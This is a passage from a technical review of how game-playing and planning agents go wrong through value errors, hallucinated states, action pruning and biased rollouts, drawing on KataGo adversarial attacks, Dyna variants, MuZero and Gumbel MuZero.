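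A network's scores for successive positions can also contradict each other. Joshi gives an example in which scores run from −1 (Black is winning) to 1 (White is winning). From a balanced position, White plays d6, and the network scores the result at 0.004, or almost exactly even. After Black's reply, it scores the next position at −0.34. Since Black is free to choose that reply, the earlier position can't be worth more than −0.34 to White if the later score is right. Joshi puts its objective value at −0.82, without saying which engine or search produced that number.

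Deeper search corrects this error. Looking one move further lowers the score to −0.34 or less, and an ordinary search with 1,000 visits avoids d6 and plays a rook move that keeps the position balanced. But because search avoids such positions, self-play rarely reaches them, and the network gets few chances to learn their value.

Joshi's algorithm, search-contempt, is meant to bring these positions into the training games:

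1. In states where the agent moves, the search selects actions as AlphaZero does.
2. In states where the opponent moves, it does the same for a small number of visits, such as five.
3. It then freezes the shares of visits that the opponent's replies have received, and draws all further replies in those proportions, however bad they turn out to be.

The simulated opponent thus keeps making the mistakes of a very short search, and the agent steers toward positions that a short search misjudges. Joshi compared this with choosing moves more randomly, the usual way to add variety to training games. With both methods set to produce the same proportion of draws in self-play, search-contempt won their match by 37 games to 17, with 46 draws. This result concerns the quality of the games. Joshi did not train a network on them, so the method has not yet been shown to remove value errors.

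The algorithm had a larger effect in queen odds chess, where the engine starts without its queen and hopes that a weaker opponent will go wrong:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search got worse when it examined more than 800 positions because it assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, and a longer search finds better replies. Its values may have been more accurate for perfect play, but they were less useful against the actual opponent.

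### Circular groups in Go

The best-documented value error in a superhuman program is in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play and searches with the exact rules. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo badly misjudges whether a group is safe from capture when its stones form a ring.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exposed this by training an *adversary*, a program built only to beat one particular opponent. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

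The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it doesn't win by being good at Go.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
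| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search reduced the losses but did not come close to correcting the error. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The error would persist in this way if KataGo misjudged nearly every position that contains the ring. The ring can stay on the board for dozens of moves, and until the search reaches the capture, the value estimates at its leaves contain the same error.

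Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed these channels much as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the error comes from the learned network, but the same network also ranks KataGo's moves, so the move ranking may be wrong too.

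KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that this weakness first came to light around 2020 or 2021 and that tests at the time also found it in other programs. One of Wang's coauthors, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

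The 97.3% figure measures how reliably an opponent who knows about the weakness can steer the game toward it, not the share of positions that KataGo misjudges. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, which helps explain how KataGo became so strong without learning to judge them.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated networks, and using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

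In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other responded to a suggestion from KataGo's developer that a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, might learn a local rule for the safety of groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

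| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a newly trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
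| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work. The two defenses that trained KataGo on ring attacks largely stopped those attacks but failed against new ones, even though a human player would find the differences between the old and new rings trivial. The retrained networks seem to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning a general rule for them.

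The transformer also lost games, so the convolutional network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely other cause is self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot rarely punishes a mistake. They didn't test this by training a program without self-play.

In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The consequences follow within a few moves, so KataGo can find them by searching more, which makes the attack much less effective. The ring attacks remained more effective against longer searches, though the newly trained adversary in the table shows that some of them also weaken at a few thousand visits.

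By 2026 KataGo had moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, says the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but gives no results for rings. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1. He had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory. As far as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the match, he did not repeat the ring attack. Until someone trains an adversary against the new networks, the 56% against the May 2024 version is a better guide to the weakness than either report.

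### Values from before a change

Tamassia and Böhmer studied what happens when values go out of date. Their agent learned to cross an 8-by-8 maze with two walls, each with one opening. They then moved the openings and gave the planner an exact transition model of the new maze, but kept the old network, whose value function still favored routes that no longer existed.

The agent earns a reward of 1 only at the goal, discounted by 0.95 per step. Walking into a wall leaves it in place without a penalty. Suppose the network scores a square in front of a closed opening as if the goal were five steps away, at 0.95⁵ or 0.77, while the actual route around takes 15 steps and is worth 0.95¹⁵ or 0.46. Each simulated bump into the wall lowers the wrong score by only 5%, so the detour scores higher only after the search simulates more than ten bumps in a row.

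When both openings had switched sides, standard AlphaZero hardly improved even with a relatively large search budget. Ignoring the old action ranker helped with some of the milder changes, but results stayed far below the best possible. Tamassia and Böhmer then modified the search so that it always followed the action with the highest estimated value, kept the useful part of its tree from one move to the next, and never returned to a square it had already visited on the same path.

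With all three changes, the agent solved every maze on a small budget. The ban on revisiting squares mattered most. Without it, performance fell to almost zero at every budget compared. Even a tree of 512 nodes stayed on the wrong side of the wall, whereas a tree of the same size built with the ban reached the goal many times.

Tamassia and Böhmer point out that an unlimited search would eventually have overcome the old values. Within practical limits, though, the agent had to search differently as well as longer. Their remedy suits a small maze, where a program can easily recognize a square it has seen before. It would not help KataGo much, because Go positions seldom repeat and the ring stays on the board while everything around it changes.

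## Values given to states that cannot occur

A value function returns a number for any input, so it scores even hallucinated states, which cannot occur. An agent cannot correct such a score by continuing from the state. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, by contrast, the position is real and has a true value, which the program could discover by playing on from it.

If a state cannot occur, the environment doesn't define what would follow it, so no score is correct. The rules sometimes still give a basis for choosing a score, as they did for the army in the lake, but they give none for a picture of a maze with no agent in it.

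When an impossible state after b2 scores 0.8, as the army in the lake did, the agent plays B instead of A. It may then encounter b2 and learn that the real state is worth 0.3, but learning the real state's value can leave the impossible state's score at 0.8.

### One bad choice or a damaged value function

The harm from a hallucinated state depends on when the agent plans. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes *decision-time planning*, which serves the agent's next choice, from *background planning*, which does not immediately improve that choice. In decision-time planning, a hallucinated state can cause one bad choice, after which the agent builds a new tree. In background planning, the agent trains on imagined experience, so the error enters the value function and affects later choices too.

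The two overlap in MuZero, which plans at decision time but also trains its action ranker to imitate the search. A hallucinated state that the search visits often can therefore influence later searches.

The classic method of background planning is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its value function and usually its model. It then takes a state *s* from its past experience, has the model predict a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ′ for some action *a*, and learns from the prediction as if it had happened:

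$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and α sets the size of the update. If ŝ′ cannot occur, the update moves the value of a real state toward an arbitrary number.

### The hallucinated value hypothesis

In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) present the *hallucinated value hypothesis*, which is that an agent learns worse behavior when planning moves the values of real states toward those of imagined ones. They propose that such updates are a major reason why Dyna agents fail with imperfect models. The value of an unreachable state depends only on its initial value and on how the value function generalizes from other states.

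One example is Borderworld, a grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal in the center and nothing elsewhere. A border that the agent cannot enter surrounds the grid. A neural network that has learned that "west" moves the agent one square left may predict the same at the edge, and so place the agent on a border square.

Suppose γ is 0.9, every border square starts with a value of 1, and the agent stands at the edge, 20 steps from the goal. The true value of its square is 0.9¹⁹, about 0.14. The imagined step into the border gives "west" a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent walks into the wall. If the wall keeps it in place, that real step gives a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which lowers the estimate slightly. The next imagined step raises it again.

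### Four versions of Dyna

Jafferjee and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing four versions of Dyna, which differed in the model and the update they used. A *successor* model predicts the state that follows a given state, and a *predecessor* model predicts the state that came before it. A *one-step* update uses the value of the adjacent state, while a *multi-step* update adds up the rewards along a longer trajectory and uses the value of its final state.

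| Version | State whose value changes | State that supplies the target |
|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | The state just before the newest prediction | The newest imagined state |
| Multi-step successor | The real state at the start | The newest imagined state |
| One-step predecessor | The newest imagined state | The state just after it, real or imagined |
| Multi-step predecessor | The newest imagined state | A real state |

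Only the multi-step predecessor version, which was new, always takes its target from a real state. The one-step predecessor version can imagine going backward from a real square into the border, and then from the border back to a real square. It updates the square it ends on toward the border's value. Jafferjee and colleagues therefore added a fifth version that stops after one backward step.

In Borderworld, the agents' model was perfect except for false transitions into and within the border, and all initial values were 1. Over 250,000 steps, the three versions that can update the values of real states toward those of imagined states improved slightly and then stalled. Their values were high near the border, and the agents kept heading there. The other two versions learned to reach the goal.

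This experiment shows that the mechanism can work as described, but both the false transitions and the misleading values were built into it. Jafferjee and colleagues also ran tests on three standard problems, using models learned from 100,000 recorded transitions. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent that did not plan, while the multi-step predecessor version did much better.

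Other results fit the hypothesis less well. In Cart Pole, two of the vulnerable versions beat the agent without planning. In Puddleworld, the version that stops after one backward step never updates toward an imagined state, yet it did worse than the agent without planning. Jafferjee and colleagues suggest that it spread information about rewards too slowly. The versions therefore differ in more than their exposure to hallucinated values, so the evidence from the standard problems is indirect.

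Continuing to train the model during play did not remove the problem. An agent that pursues a falsely high value at least collects data where the model is wrong, but a falsely low value keeps the agent away, so it never collects the data that would correct the model.

### Why the direction of the update matters

Updating an imagined state's value toward a real state's value is safer than the reverse, because the agent can visit the real state and correct its value from experience. Also, if the imagined state is impossible, the agent never has to act in it, so a wrong value there does no direct harm.

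The update can still do indirect harm, because changing a neural network's output for one state may change it for others. Jafferjee and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network can fit a state far from the real data without changing its outputs for other states. They expect more damage when a real state with a roughly correct learned value receives a conflicting target.

A backward model can also wrongly predict that a real state leads to the goal, and so raise that state's value. The agent can discover this error by visiting the state, but it cannot visit a border square. Backward prediction is also difficult when several states lead to the same state by the same action, because the model may be unable to identify which one came before.

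### Untrained values of real states

States that can occur can also cause this kind of damage. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from recorded data and from short imagined trajectories that start in recorded states. They found similar failures even when the model was perfect and every state could occur.

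If every trajectory stops after *k* steps, some states can appear only at step *k*. Their values serve as targets for earlier states, but no update changes them directly. The agent favors actions with high estimates, so it seeks out states whose values happen to be too high, and the error grows.

In a simple test environment, the estimates grew without limit and the agent ignored the real rewards. Supplying correct values for the states at the edge, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

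Sims and colleagues then took a leading method for simulated robots and replaced its learned model with the exact one. In five of nine datasets, the method's score fell from at least 87 to below 20, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The method penalizes plans when its model is uncertain. This penalty had accidentally kept the agent away from states with untrained values, but it was zero with the exact model.

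The proposed remedy is to train several value functions and use the lowest estimate, because the estimates differ most on states that training has not covered. With the exact model, this kept all nine scores above 76. The results suggest that missing training causes much of the harm that might be blamed on impossible states. Comparing value functions can still miss hallucinations, however, because the functions may agree about an impossible state that resembles familiar ones.

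### States that never exist and states out of reach

In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) try to detect hallucinated states before the agent uses them. They use the term *target* for any state or set of states that a model proposes during planning, such as a predicted next state or a more distant subgoal.

Their main example is a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. The game ends if the agent steps on lava or approaches the monster without both items. Once the agent has picked up an item, it can't put it down, so it can never return to a state in which it lacked that item.

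| Proposed state | Example | Possible error of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from here | The agent has the sword, and the target has both items | The agent rejects it and turns to a worse or riskier target |
| Never exists | A grid with no agent in it | The agent accepts it |
| Exists, but is out of reach from here | The agent has both items, and the target has neither | The agent accepts it |

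Errors involving states that exist but are out of reach are easy to overlook. Many games begin with the agent holding neither item, and the value function may score that state accurately. But the score is useless to an agent that already has both items, because it can't get back to that state. A detector can't find this error by checking the scored state alone, so it also needs the agent's current state.

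### A learned test of reachability

Zhao and colleagues add a separate network, the *feasibility evaluator*, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from state *s* to target *g*. It learns from real transitions. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, the estimate D moves toward a new target:

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ matches } g \\ \infty & \text{if the game ends at } s' \text{ without matching } g \\ 1 + D(s',g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

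No real transition ever matches an impossible target, so repeated updates push the evaluator's estimate toward infinity. The evaluator can therefore learn from experience that the agent never reaches the target, even though the agent can't learn the target's value that way.

The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps up to 15 and groups all larger numbers in a final category. Adding the first few probabilities gives the chance of reaching the target within that many steps. For a predicted next state, only the probability of reaching it in one step matters.

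If every training target came from the same game as the starting state, the evaluator would see no impossible states and few that are out of reach. In the standard mixture, half of the targets come from the same game, a quarter from other games on the same map, and a quarter from the agent's own model. For example, one game may contain a state with only the sword and another a state with only the shield. Pairing them teaches the evaluator that neither leads to the other.

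### Results with the evaluator

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 maps of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million steps and repeated each experiment 20 times. They tested the decision-time planners on new maps at four levels of difficulty.

The first planner, Skipper, proposes several subgoals and plans a route through them. About 3% of the proposed states could never exist, and about 5% existed but were out of reach. With the evaluator, Skipper judged both kinds more accurately, pursued them less often, and succeeded more often on new maps.

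LEAP, another planner, commits to a chain of subgoals, so one hallucinated subgoal can ruin the whole plan. If 8% of subgoals were hallucinated and LEAP picked three at random, about 22% of its chains (1 − 0.92³) would contain at least one. LEAP actually searches for the chain it rates highest, which can make hallucinated subgoals more likely to be chosen. It failed so often on the 12-by-12 maps that Zhao and colleagues used 8-by-8 maps instead. The evaluator improved LEAP's results on those maps too.

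Some of LEAP's gain may have come from better estimates for reachable states. The training mixture that helped LEAP most on these maps left out targets from other games, and it also gave the most accurate distances to reachable subgoals.

The evaluator also helped a Dyna agent, which skipped an imagined update if the evaluator gave the predicted state less than a 5% chance of being reached in one step. The agent's value estimates came closer to the true values, and it performed significantly better on the training maps. In preliminary tests on Atari games with DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined trajectories, the gain was negligible after 100,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal states were still changing too much for the evaluator to learn from them.

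### What the evaluator can miss

The 5% threshold can reject possible states in games of chance. Before a backgammon roll, each double has a probability of 1/36, or 2.8%, so even a perfectly accurate evaluator would reject the state that follows it. A lower threshold would keep these states but also accept more hallucinated ones.

Rejecting a state can also make a decision worse. If the evaluator removes the impossible state after b2 and the search does not replace it, only b1 remains. B's value then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, as it did when the action ranker dropped b2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tree search should generate a new prediction where necessary, but they did not test this in MuZero.

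Unless the evaluator takes the actions into account, it can also accept a reachable state that belongs to a different action, such as the state after b1 when the opponent plays b2. It does not check scores either, so it accepts a real state with a badly wrong value.

Finally, the evaluator needs a way to tell whether the agent has reached a target. An exact comparison is enough in a grid, but continuous or learned states require a threshold for how close the agent must get. Choosing that threshold would be especially hard in MuZero, whose training does not require a predicted internal state to match the one it later computes from the real observation. Zhao names the reliance on gridworlds as a limitation of the experiments.

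### When the search continues after the game has ended

A search tree can also contain states that follow the end of a game. The Tug of War agent, for example, predicted a chance of winning after its base had fallen. Suppose b2 loses the game immediately, so the correct value of B is 0. If the search continues to an imagined next state and the value function scores that state at 0.8, minimax gives B a value of 0.8, and the agent chooses B, a losing move.

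Which part is at fault depends on which part was supposed to handle the end of the game:

- **Search code.** If the program can recognize the end of a game, the search should stop there and use the final result, as AlphaZero's does.
- **Transition model.** If the model predicts that a destroyed base still has 3 health points, a correct check in the search code will not stop the search. The model is also at fault if its job is to keep a finished game unchanged but it predicts further play.
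- **Value function.** If the design lets the search pass the end of a game, the value function must give the states beyond it no further reward. It can learn this only if its training includes such states.

MuZero's search does not treat finished games differently inside the tree, so it relies on learning to handle them. In the Tug of War agent, the search code could have checked the base's health and stopped once it showed a defeat. If the model predicted the defeat correctly, this fix would have worked whatever score the value function gave to the state after it.

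## Errors in ranking and pruning actions

If the action ranker drops b2 from the example tree because of a low score, the agent plays B, even though the ranker assigned that score before the search had predicted anything that would follow b2.

Underrating an action can do more harm than overrating it. The search examines an overrated action, gets poor results and lowers its score, so the error only wastes some effort. But the search may never examine an underrated action, and then nothing corrects the low score.

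In AlphaZero and MuZero, training can lower an action's already low score. The policy that ranks actions is trained to match each action's share of search visits, so training makes an unvisited action less probable, although no search has shown it to be bad.

### Missed opportunities and false confidence

The effect of dropping an action depends on whose action it is.

| Dropped action | Agent plays | Value the agent expects | True value |
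|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, the agent's own best action | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b2, the opponent's best reply to B | B | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Each omission leaves the agent 0.3 worse off. When A is missing, the agent judges B correctly but misses a better option, whereas when b2 is missing, it is confident of winning from a bad position.

The same holds deeper in the tree. Under minimax, removing one of the agent's actions can never raise a state's value, and removing one of the opponent's replies can never lower it. An agent may therefore avoid good lines of play when its own actions are missing from the search, and enter bad ones when the opponent's replies are missing.

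False confidence is easier to notice afterward than a missed opportunity. If the opponent plays b2, the agent's predicted chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.3 in one move. A missed opportunity causes no such drop, because the agent never learns what A would have earned. In self-play, false confidence may not cause one either, because the opponent uses the same ranker and may also overlook b2.

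### When a low probability works like pruning

MuZero's selection rule, called PUCT, can shut out an action with a low enough probability as effectively as pruning would. In the full form that Schrittwieser and colleagues give, the search picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

P(s,a) is again the ranker's probability, and the term in brackets replaces the constant *c* in the earlier, simpler form. MuZero uses c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. After 800 simulations the logarithm is only about 0.04, so it hardly affects a search of that length.

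Suppose the ranker gives b1 a probability of 0.999 and b2 a probability of 0.001, and all 800 simulations pass through B. The bonus for the unvisited b2 is then

$$1.25 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$$

MuZero starts every untried action at Q = 0. In board games its values run from 0 to 1, so a value of 0 means a certain loss for the player who takes the action. The opponent's reply b2 therefore scores only its bonus of 0.035, while b1 is worth 0.1 to the opponent even before its bonus. The search never tries b2, so the agent plays B without considering that reply.

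A different starting value changes this result considerably:

| Starting value of b2 for the opponent | Where it comes from | Visits to b1 before the search tries b2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MuZero's rule | About 6,150 |
| 0.1 | Average result of the replies tried so far | About 1,000 |
| 0.7 | A correct value estimate for the state after B | 2 |

In the last row, the value function scored the position as good for the opponent, but b1 turned out badly, so an untried reply looks better than b1. This comparison is reliable only if the value function is right about the position.

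Giving every action an initial value of 1 would ensure that the search tries them all, but it would take many simulations. Go has up to 362 possible actions, so trying each once from a single position would use almost half of an 800-simulation search.

One visit shows that b2 is strong if the value function scores the resulting state correctly. Many decisive moves are harder to recognize because they look bad until several accurate follow-up moves have been played. If b2 scored only 0.05 on its first visit, its bonus would halve and the search would return to b1. If b2 also depended on a follow-up move with a probability of 0.001, the search would have to find a second unlikely move with far fewer visits.

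### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It lost the fourth game, in which Lee's move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google's account of the match. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said in his 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's sequence. A natural explanation is that the ranker gave the move such a low probability that the search hardly examined it.

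Other evidence complicates this explanation. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as placing AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, its reply to move 78. At that point the value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate did not plunge until move 87. According to the American Go E-Journal, the professional player Michael Redmond concluded that move 78 did not work.

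A low probability for move 78 might have kept the search from considering it, which would explain why AlphaGo allowed the move. It would not explain why AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, because Lee had already played move 78 by then. The ranker may have underrated the correct answer or one of Lee's later moves, or the value network may have misjudged the positions that followed. If Redmond was right, the 70% estimate may have been reasonable before AlphaGo replied and wrong only afterward.

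A search can still find a move that has a low probability. Google also puts the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000, yet AlphaGo found the move and won the game. These figures are plausibly the probabilities AlphaGo's search used, since its ranker learned first from human games, but that is also an inference.

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, discussed its mistaken answer to move 78 in a talk in June 2016. According to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang's slide listed three possible causes: an answer too deep in the tree, a weak value network, and too few similar positions in the training data. The first two had question marks next to them. A later version answered move 78 correctly, apparently after more training, which could have improved the ranker, the value network or both.

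Silver said that AlphaGo developed what the team called a "delusion" in about one game in five, and that a delusion could last for tens of moves. This persistence suggests a value error as well as a ranking error. None of these accounts reports how many times the search visited each move, which would show whether it neglected move 78 or the correct reply to it.

### One function for ranking and scoring

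Ranking and value errors are especially likely to coincide when the same Q-function ranks actions and estimates state values, as in the Tug of War agent. Suppose the function wrongly estimates the agent's chance of winning after b2 at 0.95. It then ranks b2 below b1 for the opponent, so the search prunes b2. If the search instead stops at the state after B, the function scores that state at 0.9, the value of the opponent's apparent best reply, b1, so searching one step further gives the same wrong answer.

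A separate value function might correctly score the state after B at 0.3. The difference between this score and the search's 0.9 would be a warning that the search had missed a reply. If two functions each misjudged 10% of states independently, both would be wrong in 1% of states, but a single function used for both jobs could cause both errors in up to 10%.

AlphaZero and MuZero fall between these cases, because a fault in the layers that their ranking and value outputs share can affect both.

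### How accurate the ranking must be

*Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurate a Q-function must be when it both guides a search and scores its leaves. The agent operates phone apps. It records which screens exist and where each action leads, then searches this map for a sequence of actions that completes a task.

The *critical set* contains all the actions available in the states along the best path. The agent can still find that path if it misranks actions elsewhere. Let Δ be the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions at any step of the path. If every value estimate in the critical set is off by less than Δ/2, the best action still ranks first at every step. For example, if the two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, errors below 0.05 cannot reverse their order.

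Close decisions also need more search. In the bound that Qin and colleagues derive for errors of size ε, the main term in the number of simulations grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\Delta - 2\epsilon)^2}$$

When Δ = 0.1, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.04 shrinks the remaining gap from 0.08 to 0.02 and so multiplies this term by about 16.

The guarantee for the trained Q-function is weaker than this requirement because it limits the average error, not the error for each action. Suppose the critical set has 100 actions and the function is exact for 99 of them but underestimates the best action at one step by 0.3. The agent can then choose the wrong action at that step, even though the root-mean-square error is only 0.03. The proof also applies the average error over the training data to the critical set, but those data come from the agent's searches, which may rarely visit the states that matter.

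The experiments fit the general argument. Early in training, the estimated value of the best action on critical paths was about equal to or lower than that of the other actions. With more training it became higher, and the success rate rose. Tree search also did better than taking the highest-ranked action at every step, which suggests that the search corrected some ranking errors.

### Wider search and root noise

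The simplest remedy is to keep more actions, but the increases multiply across the levels of the tree. The Tug of War agent limits how many of its own and the enemy's actions it keeps at each of two levels, which gives 3,000 leaves. Doubling all four limits would raise this to 48,000. Doubling only the enemy's two would raise it to 12,000 and still reduce the risk of false confidence.

If the transition model is learned, a wider search examines more unfamiliar actions, for which the model's predictions are less accurate. An agent with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, can examine only a small sample of them (Hubert, Schrittwieser et al., *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, 2021).

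During training, AlphaZero uses a different remedy, adding random noise to the ranker's probabilities at the root. If the noise raised an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, its bonus after 800 simulations without a visit would be 3.5 instead of 0.035, so the search would try it long before then.

This noise doesn't help the agent notice b2 while it is choosing between A and B, because b2 is one level below the root. It can help later in self-play, once B has been played and the opponent is choosing a reply, because b2 is then a root action. If the search then finds that b2 is strong, the ranker learns to give it a higher probability.

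The drawback of adding noise is that the search spends simulations on many weak actions. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) add in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that noise does not ensure that the search chooses better actions than the ranker would on its own.

### Gumbel MuZero

Search can do worse than the ranker alone, as in a small example from Danihelka and colleagues. Three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the ranker gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that picks at random with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average, but one that examines only the two most probable actions always earns 0, however accurately it values them.

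Their system, Gumbel MuZero, chooses which actions to examine partly at random:

1. It draws a random number g(a) for each action from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the action's probability.
2. It keeps the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing different actions one after another according to the ranker's probabilities.
3. It searches these actions and picks the one with the highest g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the value found by the search and σ is an increasing function.

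Danihelka and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, the chosen action is at least as good on average as one drawn from the ranker. In the three-action example, a sample of two includes the valuable action about 49% of the time, so the agent's average can approach 0.49 if σ gives enough weight to the values.

To spend its simulations efficiently, the search repeatedly drops the worse half of the remaining root actions. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which uses the method to design chemical processes, divides 200 simulations as follows:

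| Remaining actions | New simulations for each |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 |

Gumbel MuZero also changes how the ranker learns. For an action that the search did not visit, the training target uses the estimated value of the current state, so a lack of visits no longer counts as evidence against the action.

The method matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and clearly improved on them when the search had few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues tested it with as few as two simulations per move. They note that AlphaZero's original method already works well with many.

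*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the conditions for this guarantee. If the value estimate for a rare action is inaccurate, the search can still wrongly reject the action after evaluating it.

Sampling can also miss an action with a low probability. Suppose one action has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others have 0.001 each. A sample of 16 distinct actions will almost always contain the most likely action and 15 of the others. The search therefore has about an 85% chance of missing any given rare action in a single decision, though it will probably examine that action many times over thousands of training games.

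The basic version samples actions only at the root, so it reduces missed opportunities more directly than false confidence. A fuller version also changes how actions are selected deeper in the tree, giving untried replies the estimated value of the state. If the value function correctly scored the state after B, b2 would start with a high value for the opponent, and the search could find it after only a few visits.

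## Misleading rollouts

Even if the search examines b2 and predicts the right state after it, the agent can still choose B if rollouts give an inaccurate estimate of that state's value. Rollouts are simulated games in which a *rollout policy* chooses the moves for both sides. This policy has to be fast, so it is usually weak, and the average result estimates how the game would end between two weak players.

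### Sampling error and bias

Let *z* be the result of one rollout, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let V* be the leaf's value under good play by both sides. The expected squared error of an average over *N* rollouts is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[z] - V^*\right)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{N}$$

The first term is the bias, which doesn't depend on the number of rollouts *N*, and the second is the sampling error, which shrinks as *N* grows.

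In the example tree, the state after b2 is worth 0.3, but the agent wins 8 of 10 rollouts from it. If the agent won 30% of rollouts from this state on average, it would win eight or more in only about one of every 630 sets of ten, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Suppose instead that, whatever the agent plays next, the opponent has six replies. One leaves the agent with a 0.3 chance of winning, and each of the other five leaves it with 0.9. A competent opponent picks the first, but a random one picks it only one time in six, so the rollouts average (0.3 + 5 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.8. Going from 10 rollouts to 1,000 reduces the typical sampling error from about 0.13 to 0.013, which makes the agent more certain of an estimate that is still 0.5 too high.

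Growing the tree corrects this error. Once the tree includes the six replies, the search can compare them and visit the strong one most often, so b2's value falls toward 0.3. Monte Carlo tree search adds states in every round, so bias is most harmful when the decisive moves lie deeper than the well-searched part of the tree.

Some rollouts carry little information because the program stops them at a move limit and scores the game as a draw. In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson (2011) varied how often this happened in a simple racing game. The search performed close to its best once about 30% of rollouts reached a real ending.

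### Shallow traps in chess

A *shallow trap* is a position that looks normal but lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls it a level-*k* trap if the forced win takes at most *k* moves, counting both players' moves. A minimax search of depth *k* + 1, starting from the position just before the player moves into the trap, will always find it.

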